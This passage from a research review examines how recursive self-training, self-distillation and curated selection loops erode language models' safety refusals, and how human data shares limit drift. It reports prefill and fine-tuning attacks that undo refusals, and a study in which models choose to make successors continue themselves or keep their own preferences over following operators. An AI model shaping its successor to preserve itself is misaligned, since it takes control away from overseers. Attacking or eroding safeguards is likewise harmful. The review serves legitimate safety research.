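Developers routinely test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so refusals are a good place to look for values that change while everything else seems fine. In several recent experiments, models that trained on their own outputs lost much of their tendency to refuse, while their general ability stayed level or improved.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

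Safety training works mostly by changing how a model's replies begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. Llama opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable". On a set of harmful answers, the per-token KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

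Starting a reply with a refusal is almost enough to make a base model look safe. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and base models have presumably learned that pattern from human text.

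The researchers also started the chat models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals do not naturally write ones that begin to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that a low score could discourage.

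Fine-tuning can therefore undo refusals while changing the model very little. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens of its replies changed most. Harmless training data can weaken refusals too. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that became more compliant after harmless training in reasoning and then played down the harmfulness of requests in their written reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few output tokens.

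Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the model. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that base models already refuse some harmful requests (48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B). In each model they found a set of neurons, under 1% of those they searched, that could produce refusals without the rest. When they switched that set off, the refusals almost vanished.

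A change confined to the first few tokens of replies to rare requests will barely affect average text statistics, as the earlier calculation for rare contexts showed. It is not yet known whether recursive training causes such a change when nobody intends it.

### A harmless cue, absorbed repeatedly

Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher's prompt includes something extra, such as an instruction or feedback. At each position in a reply, training adjusts the weights to bring the model's next-token probabilities without the extra text closer to its probabilities with it. The model learns to answer as if the extra text were always there. If the updated model then serves as the teacher for the next round, the procedure is recursive.

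*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) applied this to Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each with 14 billion weights. The training used only 20 prompts, all harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither cue made the original models more willing to help with harmful requests, and sometimes a cue made them less willing. The model was updated after every reply and immediately became the new teacher, so this is continual training with replacement, in very small generations.

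The loop ran in two versions. In the first, the model wrote its training replies with the cue in view. In the second, it wrote them without the cue, so the cue affected only the probabilities the model had to match. The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that included none of the 20 training prompts. In the first version, with "Excellent" in view, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. With the owl cue, Phi-4's compliance reached up to 89%. Compliance was lower in the second version, at 47% to 57% with "Excellent" and 73% for Qwen3 with the owl cue.

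Scores held up on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on a test of whether models obeyed explicit instructions, such as a limit on length. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed that the model now helped with nearly every harmful request.

Two comparisons suggest that the recursion caused the rise in compliance. When the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise. When they simply fine-tuned the models on the original safe answers, compliance fell slightly. The content of the cue also mattered. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

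Small changes can add up in such a loop, as they did in the continual preference training described earlier. If the teacher is always the original model, the student can only catch up with it, but a teacher updated every round keeps moving ahead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of a reply's first tokens and that recursion amplifies the shift. This would explain the growth but not its direction, because neither harmless cue made the original models more compliant. The cues may have first moved probability from the stock refusals to other openings that still led to safe answers, with compliance following later. The experiments do not settle whether the researchers' hypothesis is correct.

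### Unsafe first, incoherent later

The models diverged further from their original versions with each pass through the 20 prompts, mostly in the first few tokens of their answers. If training went on long enough, the text itself broke down, and models began, for instance, to repeat the cue. They had stopped refusing well before that, so a developer who waited for signs of collapse would have noticed the loss of refusals too late. This is the opposite of the partial protection that the Chicago team hoped for in its experiments with installed traits, where a model that became extreme usually became incoherent as well.

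The headline figures show the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded any model that produced more than 5% broken replies, then chose from the rest the training stage with the highest compliance on a separate set of test questions. A developer who stopped training at another point might have got a safer model, but would have had no reason to prefer it without testing refusals.

Across six Qwen3 models, the change in compliance grew steadily with size, from slightly below zero at 0.6 billion weights to a rise of 64 percentage points at 32 billion. The researchers attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to text in their prompts, which makes the teacher differ more from the student. The trend may also be partly because the smaller models were already more compliant at the start, so their compliance had less room to rise. It comes from one model family and one cue, so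 it is weak evidence about commercial models, which are much larger.

In a more realistic version, a second model played an encouraging user in place of the fixed cue. It was instructed to accept refusals and request nothing further, and it began by praising Qwen3's refusals. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. A weakness of this design is that the simulated user had to respond positively to every answer, so it also praised the model once it began to comply, and nothing in the loop favoured refusing over helping. When the user instead spoke before each answer and said only how it liked explanations to be presented, compliance reached as much as 64%.

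### Adding harmless prompts

The researchers also replaced some of the 20 harmful training prompts with random harmless ones, such as a question about how many days a leap year has. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Harmful prompts among the 20 | Phi-4, cue in view | Phi-4, cue not in view | Qwen3, cue in view | Qwen3, cue not in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
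| Before training | 26% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| 15 | 99% | 79% | 88% | 49% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% | 84% | 48% |
| 5 | 90% | 75% | 72% | 14% |

Even when three-quarters of the prompts were harmless, compliance rose in every case except one, where Qwen3 became more likely to refuse than it was originally. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and the training settings varied, so small differences between rows mean little.

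Training on random harmless prompts alone did no damage, but the researchers also found particular harmless prompts that did. After training only on those, Phi-4 complied with 70% of the unsafe requests in both versions, and Qwen3 complied with 53% in one version and 83% in the other. A developer therefore cannot make the loop safe just by removing harmful requests from its training data.

The model also wrote the answers to the harmless prompts in the mixtures, and the same cue influenced the training on those answers. The harmless prompts diluted the harmful requests but added nothing from outside the loop, so they were not the kind of anchor that prevents collapse.

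### Models that set their own problems

A one-word cue is artificial. In a more practical kind of recursive training, a model writes its own problems, attempts them, and learns from its successes. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tracked refusals through 500 steps of two such methods, neither of which rewarded safety. They started with three small assistants and tested them on 520 harmful requests.

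All three models improved at the tasks and refused less. Under one method, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 70% for Qwen3-4B, from 99% to 75% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96% to 72% for Llama-3.2-1B. The other method gave similar results. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to erode refusals further, although in their runs the rates had roughly levelled off by step 500.

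This loss was smaller than under self-distillation, but it matters more in practice because it came with gains in ability that developers would want. A fall in refusals from 99% to 70% also means the model helps with 30 times as many harmful requests.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern in models trained with Absolute Zero, one of the two methods. In Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, and a program checks the results. One 7-billion-weight coding model improved from 54% to 73% on a mathematics test and from 20% to 32% on a coding test. Safety scores fell in every model they tested. When they repeated the training for two models and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually over 200 steps.

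Shao and colleagues ran two further checks to find the cause. They inspected the tasks and solutions the coding model had generated and found ordinary coding problems with nothing harmful in them. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. The resulting model gave safe replies to 52.25% of harmful requests, compared with 63.5% after self-play.

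They suggest that "optimization pressure" may be the main cause. The comparison shows that the self-play rewards were not necessary, since plain imitation of correct, harmless solutions did more damage. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that refusals depend on a few opening tokens, which almost any further training can disturb. Filtering the data for harmful content would not have helped here, because the data contained none.

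Two of the four Absolute Zero models started as base models, which had never received safety training. The caution they lost came from pretraining, so their decline is weak evidence about refusals that a developer trained in on purpose. The study's 70-billion-weight Llama assistant is a better example, and it also became less safe after training on planning tasks that a model had generated.

Refusal rates can fall even when a model's weights don't change. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model collect written lessons from its past work and read them before new tasks. After three rounds, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of a set of software problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, also found safety failures in agents that rewrite their own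 instructions, memory and tools. They searched for such failures, so their results do not show how common these are. Keeping notes is different from recursive training, but both can pass habits from one round to the next.

### What kept refusals in place

Recursion can also strengthen refusals, as Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) showed with self-distillation in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. Their teacher saw a harmful request in plain form, sometimes with an added safety instruction, while the student saw a version altered to get past its refusals. The student learned to give the teacher's refusal, even after the student had begun to comply. Attacks succeeded less often against the student than against models with the best existing defences, and the student lost little accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

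Pushing a model too hard towards refusing also causes drift. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, using refusals the model had generated itself. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe replies on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless requests on a test of excessive caution, up from 2%. In a separate comparison, training on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests corrected most of the excessive caution but lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by about four percentage points.

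Attempts to restore refusals afterward have had mixed success. *Self-Jailbreaking* concludes that a small amount of safety training after reasoning training restored refusals and left reasoning intact. Shao and colleagues trained one Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies, but its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before Absolute Zero training. That model had begun as a base model, so there was less safety training to restore.

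Liu and colleagues prevented most of the loss with a different kind of anchor. Before training, they identified a small set of internal features, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total, that refusals depended on. These features are patterns of activation that a separate program extracts. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96% to 49%, whereas changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. During self-improvement, they penalised changes in these features from their values in the original model. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved about as much as they did without the penalty. Rewarding safe replies also slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in ability.

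Liu and colleagues give two different values for the strength of the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8, which makes their result harder to check. At the higher value, they report only that refusals of harmless requests stayed below 18%, which would still annoy users. They also assume that the features responsible for refusing stay the same throughout training, but Yu and colleagues found less stability when they tracked refusal neurons in a base model during safety training. The overlap between the sets at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints, and independent searches of a single checkpoint found sets that shared only about a quarter of their neurons. Even so, the anchor held in a run of up to 5,000 steps on a larger Gemma model.

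Both the fixed teacher and the fixed features tie each new model to the first one, which already refused. Neither relies on human text.

### Human text and refusals

The self-distillation and self-play loops trained models on text that the models wrote, with no steady share of human text to limit drift. They show that a model can lose refusals under recursive training while keeping its general ability. They do not show that human text would have failed to preserve refusals, because none was added.

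Searches turned up no study that varies the share of human text and measures refusals over several generations. Such a study could make human text none, a tenth or half of each generation's data, for example, and test refusals after every round. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers part of this design, with synthetic shares from zero to 50% over one to three rounds. Performance held up when 10% to 20% of the data was synthetic, but the self-play models also kept their performance, so this result doesn't show whether refusals would hold up.

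The nearest test of human text on refusals covers a single round. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama assistants on a collection of everyday questions, from factual ones to creative writing. In one arm, people had written the answers. In the others, the answers came from a single Llama model or from several companies' models. The researchers measured perplexity on human-written answers held back from training, then sent the models 886 harmful requests. They also sent 1,120 prompts that wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past refusals. For the 8-billion-weight model, with answers from models of similar size, the results were:

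| Who wrote the fine-tuning answers | Perplexity on human text | Seriously harmful replies, plain requests | Seriously harmful replies, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 8.3 | 1.3% | 38% |
| The same Llama model | 11.0 | 3.9% | 66% |
| Several models | 6.9 | 2.1% | 59% |
| People | 4.3 | 47.2% | 54% |

The model trained on human answers scored best on the usual measure of collapse, but it gave seriously harmful replies to nearly half of the plain requests, more than ten times the rate of either model trained on synthetic answers. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate on plain requests rose from 5.5% to 23.7% after training on human answers, and was between 1.9% and 7.7% after training on synthetic answers.

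Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human answers moved the model further from its previous way of writing and so overwrote a thin layer of safety training. Synthetic answers resemble what an assistant already writes, so they change the model less. The result does not fit the hypothesis in *A Criminology of Machines* that behaviour drifts as the human share falls, unless drift means distance from typical human behaviour.

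The jailbreak results are less one-sided. All the fine-tuned versions of the smaller model became easier to jailbreak, especially the one trained on its own kind of text. The model trained on human answers gave lower-quality replies to harmful requests, scoring 2.8 out of 5 against 4.9 for the models trained on synthetic text, so some of its replies would have been less useful to someone with bad intentions. But the judge was a Llama model, and in a separate test the same model rated human-written summaries about a point lower than model-written ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the judge's bias toward model-written text.

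This experiment used one round of fine-tuning on ordinary human answers alone, whereas an anchor would mix a steady fraction of such answers with synthetic text that might include refusals. A small human share might do much less harm, or might hold refusals steady if it included examples of people declining such requests. Still, the experiment shows that lowering perplexity on human text does not necessarily protect refusals.

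## Selection of training data and how much a human share restrains it

Developers usually train only on the model outputs that a person, a reward model or a program rates highest, and users similarly repost some answers and ignore others. This selection is a hard test of the third premise, that human data counteracts whatever makes values drift, because consistent rating criteria shift the model in the same direction every time, while sampling noise does not.

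### A judge with one fixed taste

Suppose that 5% of human texts flatter the reader and that the first model flatters at the same rate. In each generation the model writes answers in pairs, and a judge keeps one of each pair as training data. If only one of the two flatters, the judge always keeps that one. A kept answer is free of flattery only when both answers were. So if a share *x* of the model's answers flatter, the kept ones flatter at a rate of 1 − (1 − *x*)², or 2*x* − *x*². People write a fraction *h* of each generation's data, nobody selects among their texts, and each model copies the proportions in its data exactly. The next model's rate is then

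$$x' = 0.05h + (1-h)(2x - x^2)$$

| Human share | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% | 22% |
| 25% | 38% | 67% | 69% |
| 10% | 62% | 89% | 90% |
| None | 81% | 100% | 100% |

With this judge, unlike in a loop without selection, the model ends up above the rate of flattery in the human data unless all the data are human. A 10% human share nearly preserved performance in the OPT-125m experiment, but here the model still flatters nine times in ten. Flattering answers need not be less fluent or varied than others, so the usual measures of collapse could show no problem.

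When a judge picks between two answers, flattery stays uncommon if more than half the training data are human, but spreads until it is the norm if less than half are. While flattery is rare, almost every flattering answer wins its pair, so selection nearly doubles the rate. A human share of *h* then multiplies that rate by 1 − *h*, which cancels the doubling when *h* is one half. A judge who picks the best of *K* answers can multiply the rate of a rare trait by up to *K*, so the human share has to exceed 1 − 1/*K* to be sure of keeping the trait rare. That is 75% for the best of four answers and 90% for the best of ten.

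A judge with only a mild preference for flattery gives developers more time. Suppose the judge picks the flattering answer in 60% of the pairs where only one answer is flattering. With a 10% human share, the rate of flattering answers is 16% after ten generations, but it still eventually levels off at 50%.

The example optimistically assumes that nobody selects among the human texts. Developers filter web pages too, as DatologyAI did for the Trinity models. If the judge chose from pairs drawn from the whole mixture, including the human texts, the model would end up flattering in 14% of its answers with a 75% human share, 40% with a 50% share and 90% with a 25% share.

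### The general theory of selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects those choices.

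In their model, a curator sees *K* outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its reward *r*, a score for how much the curator likes it. If *p_H* is the distribution of human data, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = h\,p_H(x) + (1-h)\,p_t(x)\,W_t(x)$$

$$W_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_2)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}\right]$$

Here *x*₂ to *x_K* are the other candidate outputs, drawn from the current model. Selection multiplies an output's frequency by *W*, which cannot exceed *K*. The flattery example has two candidates (*K* = 2) and a very large difference in reward.

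With no human data, the average of *e^r* rises in every generation, and it rises faster when the outputs differ more in reward. In the end, only the outputs the curator rewards most remain. Ferbach and colleagues also found that if the curator chooses from a very large number of outputs, *t* generations of selection produce the same model as a single round of preference training with a KL penalty of strength 1/*t*. After ten generations, the equivalent penalty for moving away from the first model is therefore a tenth as strong as after one. As in the continual preference training described earlier, each step is modest but nothing limits the total change.

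Adding human data limits the total, but only if there is enough of it. If the human share exceeds 1 − 1/*K*, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from human data never exceeds

$$-\ln\left(1 - (K-1)\,\frac{1-h}{h}\right)$$

With two outputs and a human share of 75%, the limit is about 0.41 nats. The same reasoning gives a stronger guarantee that no output can ever become more than 1.5 times as common as it is in human data. This is because selection can at most double an output's frequency, and human text makes up three-quarters of the mixture. Flattery in the example reaches about 1.45 times its frequency in human data. The guarantee applies to rare behaviours too. But at a human share of 50% or less, the theorem gives no limit.

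In the same analysis without selection, a chain of models that starts near the best available model of human data returns to it whatever the human share, provided that model fits human data closely enough. With selection, the chain no longer stays at that model, and every later model earns a higher average reward than the human data do. Human data still allow the loop to settle, but at a different point.

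The experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model made 50,000 images, and selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up making almost nothing but aeroplanes. In a second test the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. That rule did not favour any class by design, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. That is a far larger human share than the 10% people often quote from the collapse literature.

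### Forecasting how far selection will push

In 2026, a five-week independent project by one person measured this push in language models. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to have one of two traits, a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code, and then put them through a loop. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge compared each with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait on new prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

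The trait moved to roughly the average level among the kept answers. Predictions from that rule were off by 0.081 on average over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for predictions that nothing would change. The researcher could also estimate the effect of selection before the judge chose anything:

$$\text{shift} \approx \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidate answers, and the agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. Over 367 rounds, the product of the two accounted for about 80% of the variation in the gap between the kept answers and all the candidates. Similarly, in the theory of animal breeding, a breeder can change a herd only if the animals differ and the breeder's choices track the difference.

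Predictions of a run's endpoint based only on first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. Most of the movement came in the early rounds.

This rule combines easily with a human share, although the project did not include one. If selection shifts a trait by *s* in each generation and *r* is the human rate, the trait settles at a distance from the human rate of

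$$x - r = \frac{1-h}{h}\,s$$

This formula has nearly the same form as Taori and Hashimoto's limit for copying errors. A shift of two percentage points per generation leaves a model two points off when people write half the data, but 18 points off when they write 10%. To keep the distance within one point, people would have to write at least two-thirds of the data. The formula assumes a constant shift, but in practice the shift changes with the spread and the agreement.

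The project also tried two interventions, each in a single run. In one, the candidate answers had become so alike that the judge's choices no longer changed the trait. Adding answers from the base model made the candidates varied again, and the judge's choices began to shift the trait again. In the other, the trait had climbed near the top of its scale, and it fell after the project replaced the judge with a rule that always picked the least risky answer.

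Outside text dilutes the judge's effect if developers add it after selection. If they add it to the pool the judge chooses from, it may instead strengthen that effect by giving the judge more text to select from.

The evidence is thin in other ways. The project covered two small models, short loops and two traits, and it measured one trait by how the model described its own coding habits, not by the code it wrote. The agreement also changed as the model changed. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, some went up and others down, which cannot be predicted from the first round.

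### When the judges disagree

Real curators disagree with one another and are inconsistent over time. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, model this variation by adding random noise to each candidate's score. Without reference data such as human text, the loop still converges on whatever scores highest on average, so differences among curators do not preserve variety.

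They also found that the loop's end point is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If two opinions have exactly equal scores, both survive in their original proportions, but if one score rises very slightly, the other opinion eventually disappears. Mixing in reference data removes this sensitivity. When the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/*K*, the threshold from the flattery example, the loop has a single end point whatever model it starts from, and small changes in the scores move that end point only a little.

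Disagreement matters more when different parties select at different stages. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner picks outputs for training, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs survive by sharing and upvoting them. If the two have the same favourites, the loop converges on those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If there is no overlap, the theory predicts that the owner has more influence, because the owner's choices set the range of outputs and the public only chooses within it.

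Falahati and colleagues prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can do all three of the following: keep what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and end in the same place whichever model it starts from. The theory assumes that the original data's share shrinks to zero, as it does under accumulation, so the result does not cover loops where the human share stays constant.

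The owner's advantage also depends on how the loop is set up. If both sides selected from the same stream of outputs in turn, each with many candidates, Ferbach and colleagues' formula would add their rewards, and it would not matter who went first. A test with GPT-2, in which each side preferred sentences of a certain length, does little to settle this, because the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. When the two sides' preferred lengths did not overlap, the model settled at about four words, which fits the theory only if the second range is correct.

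The same group reached a more hopeful result about six months later. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) let each selection use one of two criteria, chosen at random. An output then has to meet only one criterion to be selected, whereas in the owner-and-public loop it had to meet both. If the criteria favour clearly different outputs, the model ends up producing a mixture of both kinds, even with no human data. Each kind's share approaches the rate at which its criterion is used, so if one criterion is used for 30% of the selections, about 30% of the outputs end up being the kind it favours.

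This acts as an anchor without any human text, but it preserves variety rather than the original proportions. Whoever sets the selection rates decides how common each kind of output becomes, regardless of how common it was in human writing. Falahati and colleagues show that the result matches a standard solution from bargaining theory, with each criterion's weight equal to its selection rate. That makes it a fair compromise between the criteria, but not necessarily fair to people whose preferences the criteria leave out.

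The minority criterion also did worse in practice than in theory. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with two favoured classes, the variety of the images, measured as class entropy, was 1.10 when the criteria were equally common and 0.03 when only one was in use. With a 30–70 split, the rarer preference practically vanished, and entropy was 0.04, compared with 0.61 for a 30–70 mixture of two classes.

Their final experiment is the closest to commercial training. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B through 30 rounds of 500 outputs each, with separate models scoring helpfulness and safety. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Using each criterion half the time kept both at competitive levels. The balanced run also kept more variety, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, against 47% to 49% in the other runs. Perplexity on held-out text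 rose in all three runs, by about 6 points in the balanced one and 8 to 9 in the others, so rising perplexity alone would not have shown a developer whether a run had stayed safe.

### When the judges' tastes follow the model

All of these theories assume that judges keep the same preferences, but people's tastes may change with what they read. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions on the subject at hand. In their model, users' preferences are a list of weights *w* on features of the output. After each round the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features φ̄ of what the new model produces:

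$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

When the loop uses only synthetic data, any output with a large enough initial lead in both the model and users' tastes comes to dominate completely. Wei and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 image generator. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. In a similar test with GPT-2 on news texts, sport grew to over 90% of the output within ten rounds when users initially preferred it.

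With enough real data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts. With 90% real images, the classes stayed close to equal for both groups of users. With 50%, aeroplanes settled at around half of the output, five times their share of the real images. The model's variety might look acceptable, since half its images still show other things, but its preference among classes has moved far from where it began.

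The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experiments suggest. It requires the synthetic share to be below a limit that depends on how sharply users choose. At the sharpness used in the main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, and the loop with 10% synthetic images was stable despite exceeding the limit. So the theorem shows that a large enough human share removes the lock-in, but it doesn't help in choosing that share.

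Wei and colleagues' method for designing the reference data is more useful. In the worst case, judges reject every output of a certain kind, and the model produces it only because the reference data contain it. Its share of the output then cannot fall below the reference data's share of the training data multiplied by its own share of the reference data. To keep each of four image classes above 8%, they used only 33% real images, but each of the four classes made up about 24% of those images. After 20 rounds, the four classes had shares of 8.4% to 11.3%, compared with 5.9% to 7.7% when they used 50% real images spread evenly over the ten classes.

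A smaller set of real data chosen from the content at risk can therefore protect that content better than a larger, representative set. The method requires developers to know in advance what they want to protect, and it assumes that models copy their data faithfully. GPT-2 did not, and the method narrowly missed its target of 15% world news, reaching 14% even though 90% of the training data were real.

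### When models choose their successors' data

A model that selects its successor's training data judges that data by its own preferences. If it favours outputs like its own, the agreement between judge and trait could stay high in every generation. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) offers some early evidence on the separate question of whether models favour successors like themselves.

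Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what the word "I" refers to when the model uses it. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, the whole model family, the model's goal or its preferences. A separate model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements. Hao and Ho then presented the models with imaginary situations in which the model was building its successor.

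In one case, the model could make its successor a continuation of itself, have it take orders from the old model, or have it follow the human operator. In another, the model prepared training data divided equally among six ideas of the self and could raise one idea's share to half.

| What "I" refers to | Made the successor its continuation | Raised its own idea of the self to half the data |
|---|---|---|
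| Model family | 48% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 67% |
| Weights | 11% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 69% |
| No added training | 4% | Not applicable |

Models without the added training told the successor to follow the operator in 96% of answers, so they do not seem to want to continue through a successor by default. But a small amount of purely descriptive training produced this wish in nearly half of the answers when the successor could share the model's family, goal or preferences. Companies already train their models on descriptions of what they are, and Hao and Ho point out that the definitions in their study are ordinary.

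The untrained models' behavior was less reassuring in a third situation. Hao and Ho told each model that it was the last one with its preferences and asked it to choose a successor's configuration. The untrained models chose one that kept their own preferences in 98% of answers. They had no option to leave the decision to the operator, so the result doesn't show that they would override anyone. A model that passed on its preferences this way would slow further drift, but it would also pass on any drift that had already happened.

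These results are answers to multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, given by models that Hao and Ho fine-tuned with a single random seed. No model chose any real training data, and nobody trained a successor. A direct test would combine this study with the five-week project. A model would pick its successor's data over several generations, while researchers varied the human share and measured whether the model's choices agreed with its own traits.

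## Whether human text carries the values that are to be kept

In the calculations so far, a steady share of human text pulls a model towards the rate at which people do something. This helps with flattery if people flatter less than the model does, but people may refuse harmful requests far less often than developers want a model to. The base models that Yu and colleagues tested refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. Suppose human text makes up 10% of each generation's data and refuses such requests 48% of the time, like the most cautious of those base models. By the neutral formula, an assistant that refuses 99% of harmful requests would fall to 94% after one generation and 66% after ten, and would eventually settle at 48%. With no human text, the same formula would leave it at 99%.

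The fourth premise, that human text carries the values to be kept, is doubtful. Human text records the conduct of a great many people, including con artists and bullies. An assistant's character is a narrow selection from that record, reinforced by later training. People have written patient explanations and polite refusals, so a model can learn both, but few people are patient at all hours with everyone who writes to them.

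### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that any further training tends to move an assistant back towards its pretraining text. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity among its datasets, and when new data arrive, it loses its fit to the smaller datasets fastest. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

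$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\cdot \Delta \text{KL}_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{align}}|\cdot \Delta \text{KL}_{\text{align}}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset and ΔKL is the change in the model's divergence from it. If a developer pretrains on 550 billion tokens and fine-tunes on 4 billion, the fit to the fine-tuning data should worsen about 140 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

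In the experiments, further fine-tuning quickly undid the effects of alignment training, and the decline slowed as the models neared their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The pull toward pretraining behaviour is better supported than the ratio of 140, because the theorem describes a model fitted to all its datasets at once, while in real training alignment comes last.

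*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples furthest from what an aligned model would have written do the most to trigger this reversion. That may be why human answers weakened refusals more than model-written ones did in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment.

### Who writes the fine-tuning data

Most human text enters in pretraining, so the share of human text in the training data would matter less if later stages settle a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage that settles them. During post-training, they repeatedly tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with three to eight billion weights, starting from the base models. The test had 550 questions about eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, taken from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. Each model answered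 every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives *v*(*T*)ₛ, the model's probability of taking stance *s* on topic *T*.

They defined two metrics for the change between a starting point *t* and a later point *t*′:

$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s \qquad\qquad \text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until the stance nears its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

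A stance "nears its extreme" when its probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches in that phase. A drift magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means that a stance became 38 percentage points more common and that nearly all of the change happened in the first 9% of training.

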